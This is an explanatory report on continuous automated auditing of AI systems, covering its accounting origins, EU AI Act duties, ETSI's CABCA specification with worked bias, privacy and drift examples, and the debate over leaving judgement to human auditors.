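# Continuous automated auditing of AI systems in support of human auditors

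## What continuous auditing means and where it came from

Continuous auditing of an AI system means checking it repeatedly and automatically against criteria set in advance. A program runs the checks on a schedule, or after an event such as a software update, and reports any failure to a human auditor. The practice comes from accounting, where researchers proposed in 1989 that such programs be built into company databases. Others applied the idea to AI in 2022. The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) has since added a legal duty for the makers of some AI systems, who must keep collecting data, for as long as a system is in use, on whether it still meets the legal requirements.

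### The vocabulary of an audit

An audit is a structured examination of whether a system or organisation meets stated criteria, and it ends in a reported conclusion. Mökander, Axente and colleagues (2021) define it similarly in *Conformity Assessments and Post-market Monitoring* and add that the subject can be a person, an organisational unit or a technical system. AI audits usually involve both the organisation and the technical system, since some legal requirements concern how a company works and others concern what its software does.

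A hypothetical example illustrates the other terms. A bank builds a system around a language model licensed from another company. The system reads loan applications, looks up the bank's lending rules in a store of documents, and recommends approval or refusal. The bank is the auditee, the organisation whose AI system the auditor examines. Its policy forbids the system from disadvantaging women. This policy is the audit criterion, the requirement against which the auditor judges the evidence. Criteria can also come from a law, a standard or a contract.

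The bank cannot run a policy sentence as a test, so it has to translate the sentence into something it can measure. It decides to measure how often the system recommends approval for men and for women with similar incomes and debts, and it allows a difference of at most 5 percentage points. The measured quantity is the metric, and the 5-point limit is the threshold. Translating a written requirement into risks, metrics, thresholds and measuring methods is called operationalization.

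In March an auditor runs 2,000 past applications through the system and keeps the outputs and logs as evidence. The difference is 3 points. The auditor compares this with the threshold and records a pass. This is the finding, the recorded result of comparing evidence with a criterion. The bank and others then gain assurance, the justified confidence that an auditor's conclusion gives to people who rely on it. Mökander and colleagues, drawing on earlier work by Brown and others, say these people include regulators who want to know whether a system is legal, companies worried about their reputation, and customers, investors and civil rights groups deciding how to deal with a company.

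How much assurance an audit gives depends partly on who carries it out. In an internal audit, the auditors work for the auditee, though normally outside the team that built the system. They have easy access to the system, but their employer has an interest in the result. In a third-party audit, the auditors work for an outside body independent of the auditee. A certification audit is a third-party audit against a published standard, such as ISO/IEC 42001, which covers how an organisation manages AI. An auditee that passes receives a certificate it can show to others.

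### How an audit goes stale

In May the bank's staff replace one document in the store of lending rules. Under the new version, the system must treat any break in employment of more than six months as a warning sign. More women than men in the test set have taken such breaks, usually after having a child, so the difference in approval recommendations between women and men rises from 3 points to 9. The audit report on file still records a pass, and checking the model's version number would not reveal the change, because the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) are the same as in March.

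This is drift, a change over time in a system's inputs, components or behaviour that can make an earlier result out of date. If the bank had run the same 2,000 applications through the system every night, the auditor would have seen the 9 points the next morning.

Minkkinen, Laine and Mäntymäki (2022), in *Continuous Auditing of Artificial Intelligence*, argue against one-off audits mainly because some systems keep learning while in use, so they may meet the criteria one day and fail them later. They concede that many AI systems use fairly static models with periodic updates. The bank's case suggests that this concession weakens the argument only slightly, because a system includes more than its model. The paper's second reason, which applies to both kinds of system, is that AI systems run and change much faster than human-led audits, which are usually cumbersome.

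### From company accounts to AI systems

Accountants faced the same problem decades earlier. They traditionally audited in cycles, for example once a month, after the transactions had taken place, and by then an error or fraud could be weeks old. In 1989 Groomer and Murthy proposed software, which they called an embedded audit module, that sits inside a database application and checks transactions as they are processed. In 1991 Vasarhelyi and Halper proposed a monitoring layer that sits outside the application and examines the data flowing through it. The later accounting literature treats these as the two standard ways to build a continuous auditing system. They differ in how deeply the auditor's software has to reach into the auditee's, and anyone who audits an AI system faces the same choice.

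In 1999 the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants defined continuous auditing as a method by which independent auditors give written assurance through a series of reports, issued at the same time as the events in question or "a short time after". By 2018, when Eulerich and Kalinichenko drew the existing definitions together, the emphasis had moved to the software. They defined continuous auditing as an electronic support system that checks defined objects against predetermined criteria and reports exceptions to the auditor. An exception is a signal that an auditor has yet to examine, so readers can conclude less from it than from a report under the 1999 definition, which carries an auditor's signed opinion. Accounting departments found in practice that exceptions can arrive in greater numbers than anyone can follow up.

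Minkkinen and colleagues looked for an established literature on the continuous auditing of AI and found only general calls for monitoring. Using the 2018 definition as a model, they defined continuous auditing of AI as an electronic system that supports auditors by continuously checking an AI system, in real time or close to it, against the applicable norms and standards. The definition deliberately covers only the technical component, although they expect it to work alongside human auditors, who would spend less time processing data and more time interpreting it. It also deliberately omits the word "principles", which earlier definitions of AI auditing had included, because they argue that a principle such as fairness has to become a norm or a standard before anyone can audit it continuously.

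They also expected the method to suit internal auditors best, at least at first, because it needs constant access to the system, which outsiders seldom have.

Ordinary performance monitoring can closely resemble continuous auditing, but it has no audit criterion and no auditor. Most companies that run software watch its speed, error rate and cost on a dashboard, and an engineer who sees a bad number repairs the fault. The same measurement can serve both purposes. The bank's engineers might plot approval rates for men and women out of curiosity, and the plot would become part of an audit if the bank set the 5-point limit beforehand, kept the record, and sent every breach to someone responsible for judging it against the policy.

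Continuous auditing of AI examines the AI system itself, whatever tools the auditor uses. A separate and growing literature covers the use of AI to audit company accounts, for instance to pick out odd transactions. Continuous auditing methods from accounting need adapting before they can be applied to AI. Minkkinen and colleagues point out that the existing frameworks follow business processes such as purchase orders and invoices. Checking whether an invoice matches its purchase order gives a yes or no answer, but judging whether a lending system treats women fairly requires a sample, a metric and a limit, and people can dispute each of these.

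The paper that gives this definition also acknowledges a difficulty with it. If the trouble with AI systems is that they are opaque and unpredictable, an automated auditing system may have the same faults and need auditing itself, and so on without end. The paper recommends keeping the checking software simple and transparent, and suggests that certificates for auditing products could help create trust in them. It also points to the "three lines of defence", an arrangement from corporate risk management in which operational managers, risk managers and internal auditors each watch for problems. Keeping the checker simple is easy when it is a script that compares a number with a threshold, but much harder when it is itself a large AI model.

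### The survey of 2022

Minkkinen and colleagues went on to ask whether the tools for such auditing already existed. They collected papers and reports on the auditing of AI through targeted searches and gave each tool or framework one point for every criterion it met out of six. By a framework they meant a conceptual model, and by a tool something an auditor can apply in practice. The six criteria were:

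- real time: the system works at, or close to, the moment of the events it checks;
- repetition: the audit process recurs regularly;
- data collection: the process gathers and evaluates data;
- automation: the checks run without a person carrying them out;
- predetermined criteria: someone has prescribed in advance what counts as a pass;
- legal requirement: the audit serves to fulfil a duty in law.

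In the paper's text, 7 tools and frameworks have high suitability (five or six points), 10 have medium suitability (three or four) and 18 have low or uncertain suitability (two or fewer). This report uses those counts, though the printed table of scores lists 8, 11 and 19.

Even the higher group overstates how much working software is available. Three entries in the table have full marks, and two of them are guidance documents from public authorities, the Information Commissioner's Office in Britain and the Personal Data Protection Commission in Singapore. The third is capAI, a University of Oxford procedure for checking conformity with the EU's law as then proposed, with an internal review protocol, an external scorecard and a summary data sheet. A company could follow any of the three and still have to write all of the software. Fairlearn, a Microsoft toolkit with a dashboard and algorithms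 for reducing unfairness, is closer to working software, and it scored five.

The scoring also has a weakness, because it weights all six criteria equally. Minkkinen and colleagues themselves conclude that automation, real-time operation and repetition make an audit continuous, while the other three criteria also apply to ordinary audits. Australia's framework for AI ethics therefore scored four points, a medium rating, without real-time operation or repetition. Repetition was the rarest criterion, met by only eight of the 38 entries in the table. So in 2022, very little of the substantial material on auditing AI systems covered how to keep auditing them. Since then, the European standards body ETSI has published TS 104 008, a specification for conformity assessment by continuous auditing, and AI companies have built auditing agents, which are AI systems that plan and carry out tests of other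 AI systems.

### What EU law requires, and from when

Much of the later work takes its criteria from the AI Act. The Act's heaviest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which fall into two groups. Annex III lists sensitive uses, including biometric identification, the administration of justice and assessing people's creditworthiness, so the bank's system would belong there. Annex I lists product-safety laws, such as those on medical devices. An AI system is also high-risk if a product covered by these laws needs an outside assessment and the system is either that product or a safety component of it. The duties fall mainly on the provider, the organisation that develops the system or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. Four articles matter most for continuous auditing.

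Article 9 requires a risk management system. The provider must identify the risks that an AI system poses to health, safety and fundamental rights, take measures against them, and repeat this throughout the system's life. It must also test the AI system against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" suited to the system's purpose. This is close to the language of continuous auditing, but the provider chooses the metrics and sets the thresholds.

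Article 15 requires a high-risk system to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently in these respects throughout its life. Robustness here means withstanding errors, faults and inconsistencies, including those that arise from the system's contact with people and other systems. The provider must state the accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use. The article sets no numerical threshold for an appropriate level.

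Article 43 covers conformity assessment, which determines whether a system meets the requirements before it goes on the market. For most uses in Annex III, the provider does this assessment itself. Some biometric systems need assessment by a notified body, an outside organisation designated by a national authority, and products under Annex I follow the procedure in their own safety law. Where a notified body has approved a provider's quality management system, it also audits the provider periodically. Mökander and colleagues, writing about the Commission's first proposal, saw these procedures as in effect an auditing system and asked for stronger safeguards where providers assess themselves.

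A provider must repeat the assessment after a "substantial modification". The Act defines this as a change made after the system has gone on the market or into service that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment, and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. For systems that keep learning, changes that the provider determined in advance and documented do not count. Whether the bank's new document would qualify depends on whether the bank had planned for changes to its lending rules and on how the change affected compliance, which the bank can only determine by measuring.

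Article 72 of the European Union's AI Act covers post-market monitoring. After releasing a system, the provider must actively and systematically collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime, so that it can evaluate the system's "continuous compliance" with the requirements. (Papers on the 2021 proposal call this Article 61.) Of the four articles, this one comes closest to a legal basis for continuous auditing, although it does not require automated checks and it makes the provider, not an auditor, responsible for the evaluation.

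Many papers on compliance give outdated dates for these duties. Under the original Act, the rules for Annex III systems were to apply from 2 August 2026 and those for Annex I products a year later. The Commission proposed a postponement in November 2025, and the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), published in the Official Journal on 24 July 2026, made it law. Articles 9 and 15 now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems under Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to those under Annex I. Articles 43 and 72, which are in other parts of the Act, keep the general date of 2 August 2026. They have little practical effect yet, because the requirements they refer to and the rules that classify a system as high-risk have been postponed. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to issue guidance on the monitoring plan, with a template.

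Systems already on the market when the rules begin to apply are exempt until their design changes significantly. A recital of the original Act treats a significant change as equivalent in substance to a substantial modification. For systems intended for public authorities, the exemption ends on 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

The main reason for the delay was that the technical standards were late. European standards bodies write harmonised standards at the Commission's request, and the EU lists them in its Official Journal. A provider that follows one may presume that it complies with the requirements the standard covers. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act*, a timeline last updated on 21 October 2026, the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. Only one harmonised standard, on quality management in the provider's organisation, had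 appeared by October 2026. The others were still in development, so providers had no harmonised standard to consult on how accurate a system must be under Article 15.

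## The case for measuring conformity continuously

ETSI's committee for testing methods and Fraunhofer FOKUS, a research institute in Berlin, hold that a company can measure whether its AI system conforms to the rules much as it measures the system's speed or cost. The company first writes down what laws, standards and policies require of the system. It then turns each requirement into a measurement with a limit, and software takes the measurements and reports the results for as long as the system is in use. ETSI's specification TS 104 008, *Continuous Auditing Based Conformity Assessment for AI-enabled systems* (2026), gives the fullest account of the method, which it calls CABCA for short.

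The committee and the institute are closely connected, so their agreement is best treated as a single opinion. According to Fraunhofer FOKUS's *Continuous auditing of AI systems in accordance with the EU AI Act*, the institute had a key role in the consortium behind the specification. Jürgen Großmann, who chairs the committee's AI working group, works at the institute and co-wrote earlier papers on the method.

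The argument for measuring conformity continuously starts from the gaps between audits, which usually last six to twelve months according to Fraunhofer FOKUS's web page *Continuous Auditing Based Conformity Assessment*. In *Towards a Risk-Based Continuous Auditing-Based Certification for Machine Learning*, Knoblauch and Großmann (2023) discuss companies that practise MLOps, which means automating data preparation, model training and release. They write that each new model can give different predictions, and that no auditor looks at it until the next certification. A company that released a model every week and renewed its certificate once a year would put about 50 models into use based on an audit of one.

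ETSI also argues from the structure of the AI Act. The results of a provider's risk management and post-market monitoring go into its technical documentation, and its quality management system has to include both processes. An assessor then examines the documentation and the quality management system as evidence, and the provider signs a declaration of conformity based on that assessment. Every later step depends on the first results, so if those are a year old, the declaration describes the system as it was a year ago. A provider that collects evidence continuously can keep the whole file current.

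### How the process differs from a traditional audit

ETSI compares CABCA with ISO 19011, the international guideline for auditing management systems, in its 2018 edition. The two have the same six steps.

| Step | Audit under ISO 19011:2018 | CABCA |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements | The auditors identify them once per audit, during planning | The organisation compiles them before the first run and maintains them as a standing document |
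| Planning | The auditors set the scope, objectives and strategy according to risk | The auditee does this too, and also defines the metrics and configures the software |
| Evidence | The auditors hold interviews, observe work and read documents over a fixed period | Software collects logs, test results and data samples throughout the system's life |
| Findings | The auditors weigh the evidence against the criteria | Software compares each result with a threshold |
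| Reporting | The auditors issue a report at the end | Software updates the report and the conformity status in every cycle |
| Follow-up | The auditors check later whether the auditee has corrected the faults | The next cycle of measurements shows whether the correction worked |

The biggest difference between a traditional audit and CABCA is when people use their judgement. A traditional auditor weighs the evidence after collecting it. Under CABCA, the auditee normally makes most of those decisions beforehand by choosing the metric and the threshold, which the software then applies to every result. This creates a risk that a company will choose a test it can easily pass.

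The comparison has become slightly outdated since January. ISO's *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026) replaced the 2018 edition in May. FSNS's *Remote Audits, AI, and Risk Take Center Stage in ISO 19011:2026*, a guide for food companies, reports that the new edition takes account of remote audits, digital systems and AI. Current audits may therefore rely less on site visits and paper than the middle column suggests.

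An organisation also needs a lot in place before it first runs CABCA. ETSI requires infrastructure for continuous monitoring, staff who understand both the AI system and the applicable rules, and an AI training programme for everyone who develops, runs or oversees the systems. Each system needs a named owner with the authority to allocate resources and accept risks. The organisation sets up the method separately for each system, though it can reuse much of the work for similar ones.

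### Scoping: which requirements count

In the scoping step, the auditee gathers every requirement that applies to the system. These can come from laws, international and European standards, industry guidelines, contracts with suppliers and the company's own policies. ETSI calls the resulting document the conformity specification.

Requirements from different sources can conflict, so ETSI ranks them. Binding law prevails over harmonised standards, which prevail over industry practice and company policy. If the bank's policy allowed a difference of 5 percentage points between men and women and a law allowed only 3, the bank would have to write the 3-point limit into its conformity specification.

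ETSI also sets conditions for including a source. The source must have some recognised authority and clear terms of use, cover the essential aspects of quality for the system, and either contain measurable quantities or allow someone to derive them. The last condition fits awkwardly with the ranking, because a law binds the auditee whether or not anyone can derive a number from it. ETSI does not explain what the auditee should do with a legal duty that fails this condition.

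A basic assumption of ETSI's method is that the chosen standards, regulations and ethical guidelines "can be consistently interpreted and practically operationalized" for any type of AI system. Much of the dispute about continuous auditing concerns whether this is true of legal requirements. One of the method's designers was more cautious before the specification came out. In *Continuous Auditing Based Conformity Assessment*, Knoblauch (2023) told a testing conference that turning requirements into metrics can still be subjective, and that some aspects of a system matter to its overall quality but can't be measured.

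Harmonised standards would make the assumption easier to defend. ETSI expects that they could supply test methods and numerical thresholds for accuracy, robustness and bias, which an auditee could copy into its own checks. Nearly all of those standards are still unfinished, so each auditee has to choose most of the thresholds itself.

### Operationalization: from a requirement to a measurement

Operationalization takes the conformity specification and produces instructions that software can follow. ETSI divides the work into stages. The bank from the earlier example would record something like this:

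- Quality dimension, a broad category of quality: avoidance of unwanted bias.
- Risk, a way in which the system could fail in that category: it recommends refusal more often for women than for men with similar finances.
- Requirement, a specific statement that someone can check: recommendations for men and women with similar incomes and debts differ by no more than a set amount, and the bank checks this every night.
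- Metric: the difference in approval rates, in percentage points, with a threshold of 5.
- Measurement: a script runs the 2,000 test applications through the system and compares the results.

ETSI requires at least four quality dimensions: avoidance of unwanted bias, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. For each dimension, the auditee documents the risks and addresses each one with a requirement or some other measure. However, if the auditee accepts a risk, the assessment excludes it. A status of "compliant" therefore covers only the risks that the auditee chose to address, and readers need the list of accepted risks to know what the status leaves out.

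The auditee must justify every threshold based on the system's intended use and operating setting, and must refer to the system's risk class. The bank would have to explain why 5 points is acceptable in a lending system that the AI Act classes as high-risk. An outsider could then dispute the explanation, which is harder to do when the limit is in a script with no explanation. ETSI does not define how good a justification has to be, and it gives thresholds only in its examples.

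The rules on measurement uncertainty are looser. The auditee must identify the known sources of uncertainty, including any randomness in the AI system or the testing tools, and must describe how repeatable the measurement is. If a testing tool contains AI, the assessment of uncertainty must cover that part too. But ETSI only recommends quantifying the variation, for instance with a standard deviation or a confidence interval, and allows the auditee to document it another way. An estimate of the variation matters for systems built on language models, which can give different answers to the same input. If the bank's system scored 4.8 points one night and 5.2 the next, its status would change from pass to fail, and without an estimate of the normal variation nobody could tell whether the system had changed.

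The auditee puts all of this into a single machine-readable file, the operationalization specification. The assessment software reads this file as its configuration, and a document for human readers comes from the same file. This is one of the better ideas in the method, because in many organisations different people maintain the written policy and the script meant to enforce it, and over time the two stop matching. Here, an auditor reading the document sees the same thresholds that the software applies.

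The file also provides traceability, meaning a reader can follow the links between items in both directions. An auditor can trace a failed result back to its metric, then to the quality dimension, the risk, and finally the law or policy behind it. When a law changes, the auditee can find every check that depends on it.

Many AI systems contain parts from other companies, such as the language model that the bank licenses. ETSI covers these parts with what it calls nested operationalization. The supplier runs its own assessment and publishes the status through an interface, and the bank's file includes a measurement that queries this interface. The supplier can do the same with its own suppliers, and each company vouches only for its own part. The bank learns quickly if the model loses its conformity status. It still has to test the complete system, because the supplier's status would not have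 reflected the change to the lending rules in May.

Before the checks begin, stakeholders, whom ETSI defines as anyone with an interest in the system, review and approve the file. They do so again only if the system, its data or its conformity specification changes significantly, but they review the assessment reports frequently. Because stakeholders approve the file separately from the reports, an auditee must agree its threshold in advance and cannot quietly choose a more convenient one after seeing the result. How much protection this gives depends on who approves the file, and ETSI does not specify which stakeholders must agree.

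### The assessment cycle

Once the file is ready, the assessment runs in cycles, each started by a trigger. ETSI calls a trigger proactive if the auditee plans it, as with a weekly schedule or a system update. Reactive triggers respond to a sign of trouble, such as a marked shift in the data, a drop in performance or a security anomaly. Every deployment of a new model also starts a cycle.

The bank's case shows why a system needs both kinds of trigger. Replacing a document in the store of lending rules does not deploy a new model, so the deployment trigger would not have fired. The bank could have defined any change to the document store as an update that starts a cycle, but only if someone had thought of it beforehand. A nightly schedule starts a cycle whether or not anyone anticipated the change.

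In each cycle, the software collects evidence, which during operation includes logs, the model weights in use, inputs and outputs, configuration files, incident reports and records of changes. Some metrics can be read directly from a log, while others require a full set of tests. The software compares each value with its threshold, records any deviation as a finding and produces a report that links each result to its requirement and supporting evidence. The report gives the system a status of compliant, partially compliant or non-compliant. When results miss their targets, the earlier status must be withdrawn or adjusted. Once the auditee has made a correction, the next cycle tests it.

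ETSI also requires the auditee to store the measurements, comparisons and reports so that a later auditor can search them and trace each one to its cycle and version of the file. The developer sees all the detail, a regulator sees the conformity status, the deviations and the links to legal requirements, and people the system affects see public summaries on fairness, transparency and safety.

The auditee sets how often each requirement is checked, although ETSI describes the process as real-time. In ETSI's two worked examples, the scheduled checks run once a week and once a day, which is still far more often than once a year.

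### A support assistant that passes

In the first example in the ETSI specification, a fictional company called ACME has an AI assistant that reads customer support tickets, summarises them and drafts replies for a human agent. The risk is that names, email addresses or phone numbers could end up in the summaries or the system's logs. ACME's conformity specification cites Article 15 of the AI Act and Article 25 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which requires companies to build data protection into the design of their systems. The quality dimensions are privacy and accountability.

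Personal data must not appear in readable form in answers or logs. ACME checks this every week and whenever it deploys a new version. The metric is the proportion of outputs and log entries in which a scanner detects personal data, and the threshold is 0.5%. The scanner uses a language-processing model to look for names and a pattern search to look for strings of characters that resemble email addresses or phone numbers. ACME keeps the results for 180 days.

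In the July 2025 report, the measured rate is 0.3%. This is below the 0.5% limit, so the check passes and the system receives the status "conformant". The true rate could be somewhat higher or lower because of sampling error.

The requirement allows no personal data, but the threshold allows it in one entry in 200. ETSI explains that a limit of zero is often impractical because detection tools raise false alarms, and that the engineering team documented a rate below 0.5% as an acceptable risk. False alarms, such as mistaking a product name for a person's name, make the measured rate too high. Scanners can also overlook real names, which makes the rate too low, but ETSI's explanation does not mention this error. The engineers' note also does not establish whether data protection law would accept one leak in 200 entries.

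The example also does not fully follow ETSI's own rules. Because the scanner contains an AI model, the uncertainty assessment has to cover that model, but the measurement record has no field for uncertainty. The requirement's record links to the law and the quality dimensions, but the risk has no separate record, although ETSI's chain of traceability includes risks. ACME's auditor would have to ask for both.

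### A demand forecaster that fails

In the second example, a company predicts the coming week's sales of thousands of products for an online retailer, which uses the forecasts to decide how much stock to hold. The model learned from past sales, so if customers start to behave differently, the live data will no longer resemble the training data, and the retailer may end up with too much stock or too little. The conformity specification cites Articles 9 and 15 of the AI Act, the quality dimensions are robustness and accuracy, and the requirement is to detect and address significant drift. The company checks for drift daily and after each deployment.

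Its metric is the Population Stability Index, a common measure of how far the distribution of a variable has moved. To compute it, an analyst divides the variable into ranges, or bins. For each bin, *q* is the share of the training data that falls into it and *p* is the share of the recent data. The index is a sum over all the bins:

PSI = Σ (*p* − *q*) × ln(*p*/*q*)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. A bin whose share has not changed contributes zero. If the share has risen or fallen, the two factors have the same sign and their product is positive, so a rise in one bin cannot cancel a fall in another.

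Suppose the variable is the price of the products customers order. In the training data, 50% of orders were in the low price band, 30% in the middle band and 20% in the high band. In the recent data, the shares are 30%, 30% and 40%.

| Price band | *q* (training) | *p* (recent) | *p* − *q* | ln(*p*/*q*) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.50 | 0.30 | −0.20 | −0.511 | 0.102 |
| Middle | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
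| High | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.693 | 0.139 |

The products add up to about 0.24. By the rule of thumb ETSI cites, an index below 0.1 means the data are stable, 0.1 to 0.25 indicates moderate drift, and anything higher major drift. The company in the example sets its threshold at 0.20, which gives it a warning before the drift counts as major. At 0.24, the three price bands would fail the check.

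The result depends on the choice of bins. If the analyst merged the low and middle bands, the same orders would shift from 80% and 20% to 60% and 40%, giving an index of about 0.196, and the check would pass. ETSI requires the auditee to define each metric precisely enough to rule out different interpretations, but the record in the example contains the threshold of 0.20 without the bins. It also contains only one index for a system that probably uses many variables, with no indication of whether this is an average or the highest value. An auditor would need both details before relying on the index.

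In the report for the first week of August 2025, the index is 0.27, and the check fails. The report records that the index has been above the threshold for three consecutive days, and the status becomes "non-conformant (temporary)". Under the report's corrective plan, the company has until 15 August to retrain the model on recent data and update how it rescales the input variables.

ETSI presents this as the full loop, since later cycles will show whether the correction has worked. For this metric, that confirmation is weaker than it looks, because the index compares recent data with the training data. Adding recent data to the training set will tend to lower the index even if the new model forecasts badly. To check whether the retailer's forecasts have improved, the company would have to compare predicted sales with actual sales, which requires a second metric under the accuracy dimension.

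### Three paths to a verdict

The measurements are the same whoever relies on them, but ETSI describes three paths from a report to a verdict on conformity.

On the self-assessment path, the provider audits itself, and no outsider needs to be involved. Its staff review the report, record the status and announce it to customers and others.

On the third-party path, the provider gives the report and the evidence to an independent body, which makes its own assessment and normally issues an opinion. The provider can also open a secure interface that lets the body's software fetch new results automatically.

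The certification path builds on one of the other two paths. An accredited certification body audits the existing report and its evidence, then issues or refuses a certificate.

On all three paths, the auditee defines the scope, leads the operationalization and runs the software. An outside auditor verifies or formally accepts the scope and the operationalization "where applicable", and judges the evidence that the auditee provides. ETSI requires auditors to be independent and objective, but on the self-assessment path independence seems to mean at most that the staff who review the results are separate from those who built the system.

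Knoblauch and Großmann's earlier design, Continuous Audit-Based Certification, gave outsiders a larger role. It always involved an auditee, an auditor and a certification body. In one of their examples, a company has to keep at least 95% of its customer records complete and correctly formatted. The company's software counts the records and the errors and sends both totals to the auditor with the raw logs. The auditor then calculates the percentage and compares it with the 95% minimum.

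The design also protects against tampering. The auditor inspects the setup and takes a cryptographic fingerprint that would change if anyone altered the code or configuration. Each delivery of evidence carries the auditor's signature, which the receiving software checks before evaluating the data. The 2026 specification calls for encrypted storage and integrity checks, but does not require an auditor to seal the measuring software in this way.

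For certification, the ETSI specification describes a "living certificate". An ordinary certificate records the outcome of an audit and normally stands until the next one. With a living certificate, the certification body's software reads the provider's evidence continuously and can renew or revoke the certificate in response. ETSI makes the provider liable for supplying the evidence and for its integrity, and the certification body liable for applying the certification scheme's rules correctly and impartially.

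Those rules would have to specify when a certificate lapses. If the demand forecaster had a living certificate, it could lapse on the first day above 0.20, after the third day, or only if the company missed its deadline of 15 August. Revoking it immediately would give customers the most current information, but a system close to its threshold might lose and regain its certificate several times a month. A grace period would avoid this but would leave a certificate in force for a system known to be failing. ETSI's label "non-conformant (temporary)" suggests some kind of grace period, but the specification leaves the details to each scheme.

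### Legal standing

TS 104 008 is a technical specification, not a harmonised standard, so a provider that follows it gains no legal presumption of complying with the AI Act. The Act does not require the method either. ETSI acknowledges this and describes CABCA as a proposed way of meeting the Act's intent. It also predicts that future harmonised standards will probably require continuous assessment. If that happens, companies that have already adopted CABCA will have a head start. For now, CABCA is legally useful for the evidence it produces, which a provider can use in its technical documentation and post-market monitoring. In its announcement of the specification, ETSI (2026) emphasises support for post-market monitoring.

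### Trials and adopters

The oldest practical evidence comes from cloud computing. Knoblauch and Großmann describe a pilot in the European project EU-SEC that used an earlier form of the method to check the security of two services for exchanging sensitive personal data between banks and regulators. A tool called Clouditor gathered evidence from each service through an audit interface and assessed it against requirements from the Cloud Controls Matrix, an industry catalogue of security measures. The pilot's certifying body received the results and issued a certificate.

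The pilot showed that software can collect evidence from a working service and deliver it in a form that a certifier will accept. It covered only some of the requirements, and cloud security suits the method well because its standards are well established and a program can often check a security setting directly. Knoblauch and Großmann argue that AI poses a similar task because in both fields someone has to translate general requirements into measurements. They concede that people still have to do that translation and assess the results, and that automation narrows some aspects of the quality assessment.

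The same two researchers presented the idea to ETSI's testing committee in 2022 in *Continuous Auditing Based Certification for ML-enabled Systems*. Knoblauch and Shrestha (2025) later applied CABCA to a medical AI system that answers questions about radiology images, in *Continuous Auditing Based Conformity Assessment for AI Systems*. They took their criteria from part of a questionnaire on AI in medical devices by IG-NB, an association of notified bodies in Germany. This application is closer to the intended use than cloud storage, but it remains a proof of concept on a single system.

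Commercial products have started to appear since the specification came out. Knogin's *ETSI CABCA AI System Quality Audit*, a software vendor's product page from May 2026, describes a module that runs quick scans weekly, a full set of checks monthly and a documentation review quarterly. New model versions, drift, security incidents and drops in accuracy also start a cycle. The module scores every system against the same nine quality criteria, taken from another ETSI document, and produces a conformity record without manual intervention. This is simpler than the process in TS 104 008, where the auditee derives the checks from the requirements for its particular system and a person reviews the report on the self-assessment path. The page gives no customer results, so it is evidence that companies are selling the method but provides little information about how well it works.

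The specification is still in its first version, 1.1.1, but Knoblauch and Großmann, who wrote it, have already proposed a broader use. Their paper *Automating Lifecycle Compliance* (2026) applies CABCA to general-purpose AI models as well as high-risk systems. The software would evaluate a model's capabilities and risks against thresholds and keep producing a "continuously valid" declaration of conformity. This would extend the living-certificate principle to the provider's own statement that it complies.

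ETSI's testing community has been more measured about automation. Speakers at its April 2026 conference warned that automation does not guarantee quality by itself and that testers still need human insight and knowledge of the field (ETSI, 2026). ETSI described a shift in mood from "more automation" to "better evidence", and cited TS 104 008 as support for it. A direct test of the case for continuous measurement would be to run CABCA and a periodic audit on the same AI system for a year, then compare how many failures each one finds and how long each takes to find them.

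## The case for automating the evidence and leaving the judgement to auditors

Several researchers and one national regulator want software to collect, check and organise the evidence about an AI system, and a human auditor to interpret it and take responsibility for the conclusion. Most of ETSI's method is compatible with this. But when a result misses its threshold under ETSI's method, the software records a finding and updates the system's conformity status. The researchers and the regulator would instead treat the miss as a reason for an auditor to investigate and decide what it means.

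### Who does what

Minkkinen and colleagues describe two levels of automation in their closing discussion. At the lower level, the software gives auditors extra information, for instance about an algorithm's fairness. At the higher level, it runs most of the audit, while a person watches and steps in when it makes a wrong decision.

Minkkinen and colleagues also acknowledge that handing audit work to machines seems to reduce the human oversight that AI ethics guidelines widely call for. They argue that it can instead increase oversight, because people who no longer do the mechanical work can concentrate on it. An auditor who spends a week extracting logs and calculating approval rates has little time left to ask whether approval rates are the right thing to measure. Minkkinen and colleagues add that this benefit depends on how the auditing system is designed, and they leave open which tasks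 to automate.

They expect internal auditors to benefit first because those auditors would have access to the system. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) explains why this access is likely. An internal audit team reports directly to the board, and companies normally intend it to have unrestricted access to internal information. Gomez, Buick and colleagues also find that results from tests of a model's behaviour go out of date fastest, because people keep finding new ways around its safeguards, while governance findings last longer because committees and reporting lines seldom change. This suggests that a live feed is most useful for model tests, and that an occasional review may be enough for governance.

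In *Who Does What in AI Auditing?*, Park, Barreto and colleagues (2026) set out how to divide auditing work between people and AI agents, a question Minkkinen and colleagues left open. They studied audits of shopping chatbots and held 15 meetings with three e-commerce practitioners over four months. They sorted the work into tasks to automate, tasks that a person does with an AI agent's help, and tasks to reserve for people. Agents suggest test prompts, flag possible failures, draft reports and combine the finished reports in a dashboard. The auditor decides what to test, what counts as a failure and what goes into the report, and the company's staff decide which findings need action.

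They argue for leaving the judgement to auditors because whether an answer is harmful depends on who asked and what that person will do with it, which models still judge unreliably. However, the auditors in their trial often accepted the agents' assessments and drafts with little change, so giving auditors the decision does not guarantee that they judge the case themselves.

### AuditMAI, a design for the evidence

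In *AuditMAI*, Waltersdorfer, Sabou and colleagues (2024) designed the part of the work that machines would do. They define auditability as an auditor's ability to obtain accurate and relevant evidence for answering concrete questions about an AI system. AuditMAI is built around these questions instead of the metrics with thresholds that ETSI's method uses. A question such as "Which measures did the developers take against bias?" has no threshold, but software can still find the records that answer it.

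The design grew out of two projects. In one, a federal agency used machine learning to extract key facts from environmental permits so that staff could search them. Operators wanted to track the system's confidence in each type of fact over time, and legal analysts wanted to know whether a particular run had succeeded. In the other, small health companies stored their users' data on a shared platform for researchers to analyse. Auditors needed to know whether the platform had checked users' consent and which software libraries a study had used.

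The researchers derived four requirements from workshops with the project partners. An auditing system should help people identify the relevant records, collect them in many formats, automate their collection and management, and make them easy for people with little technical knowledge to analyse.

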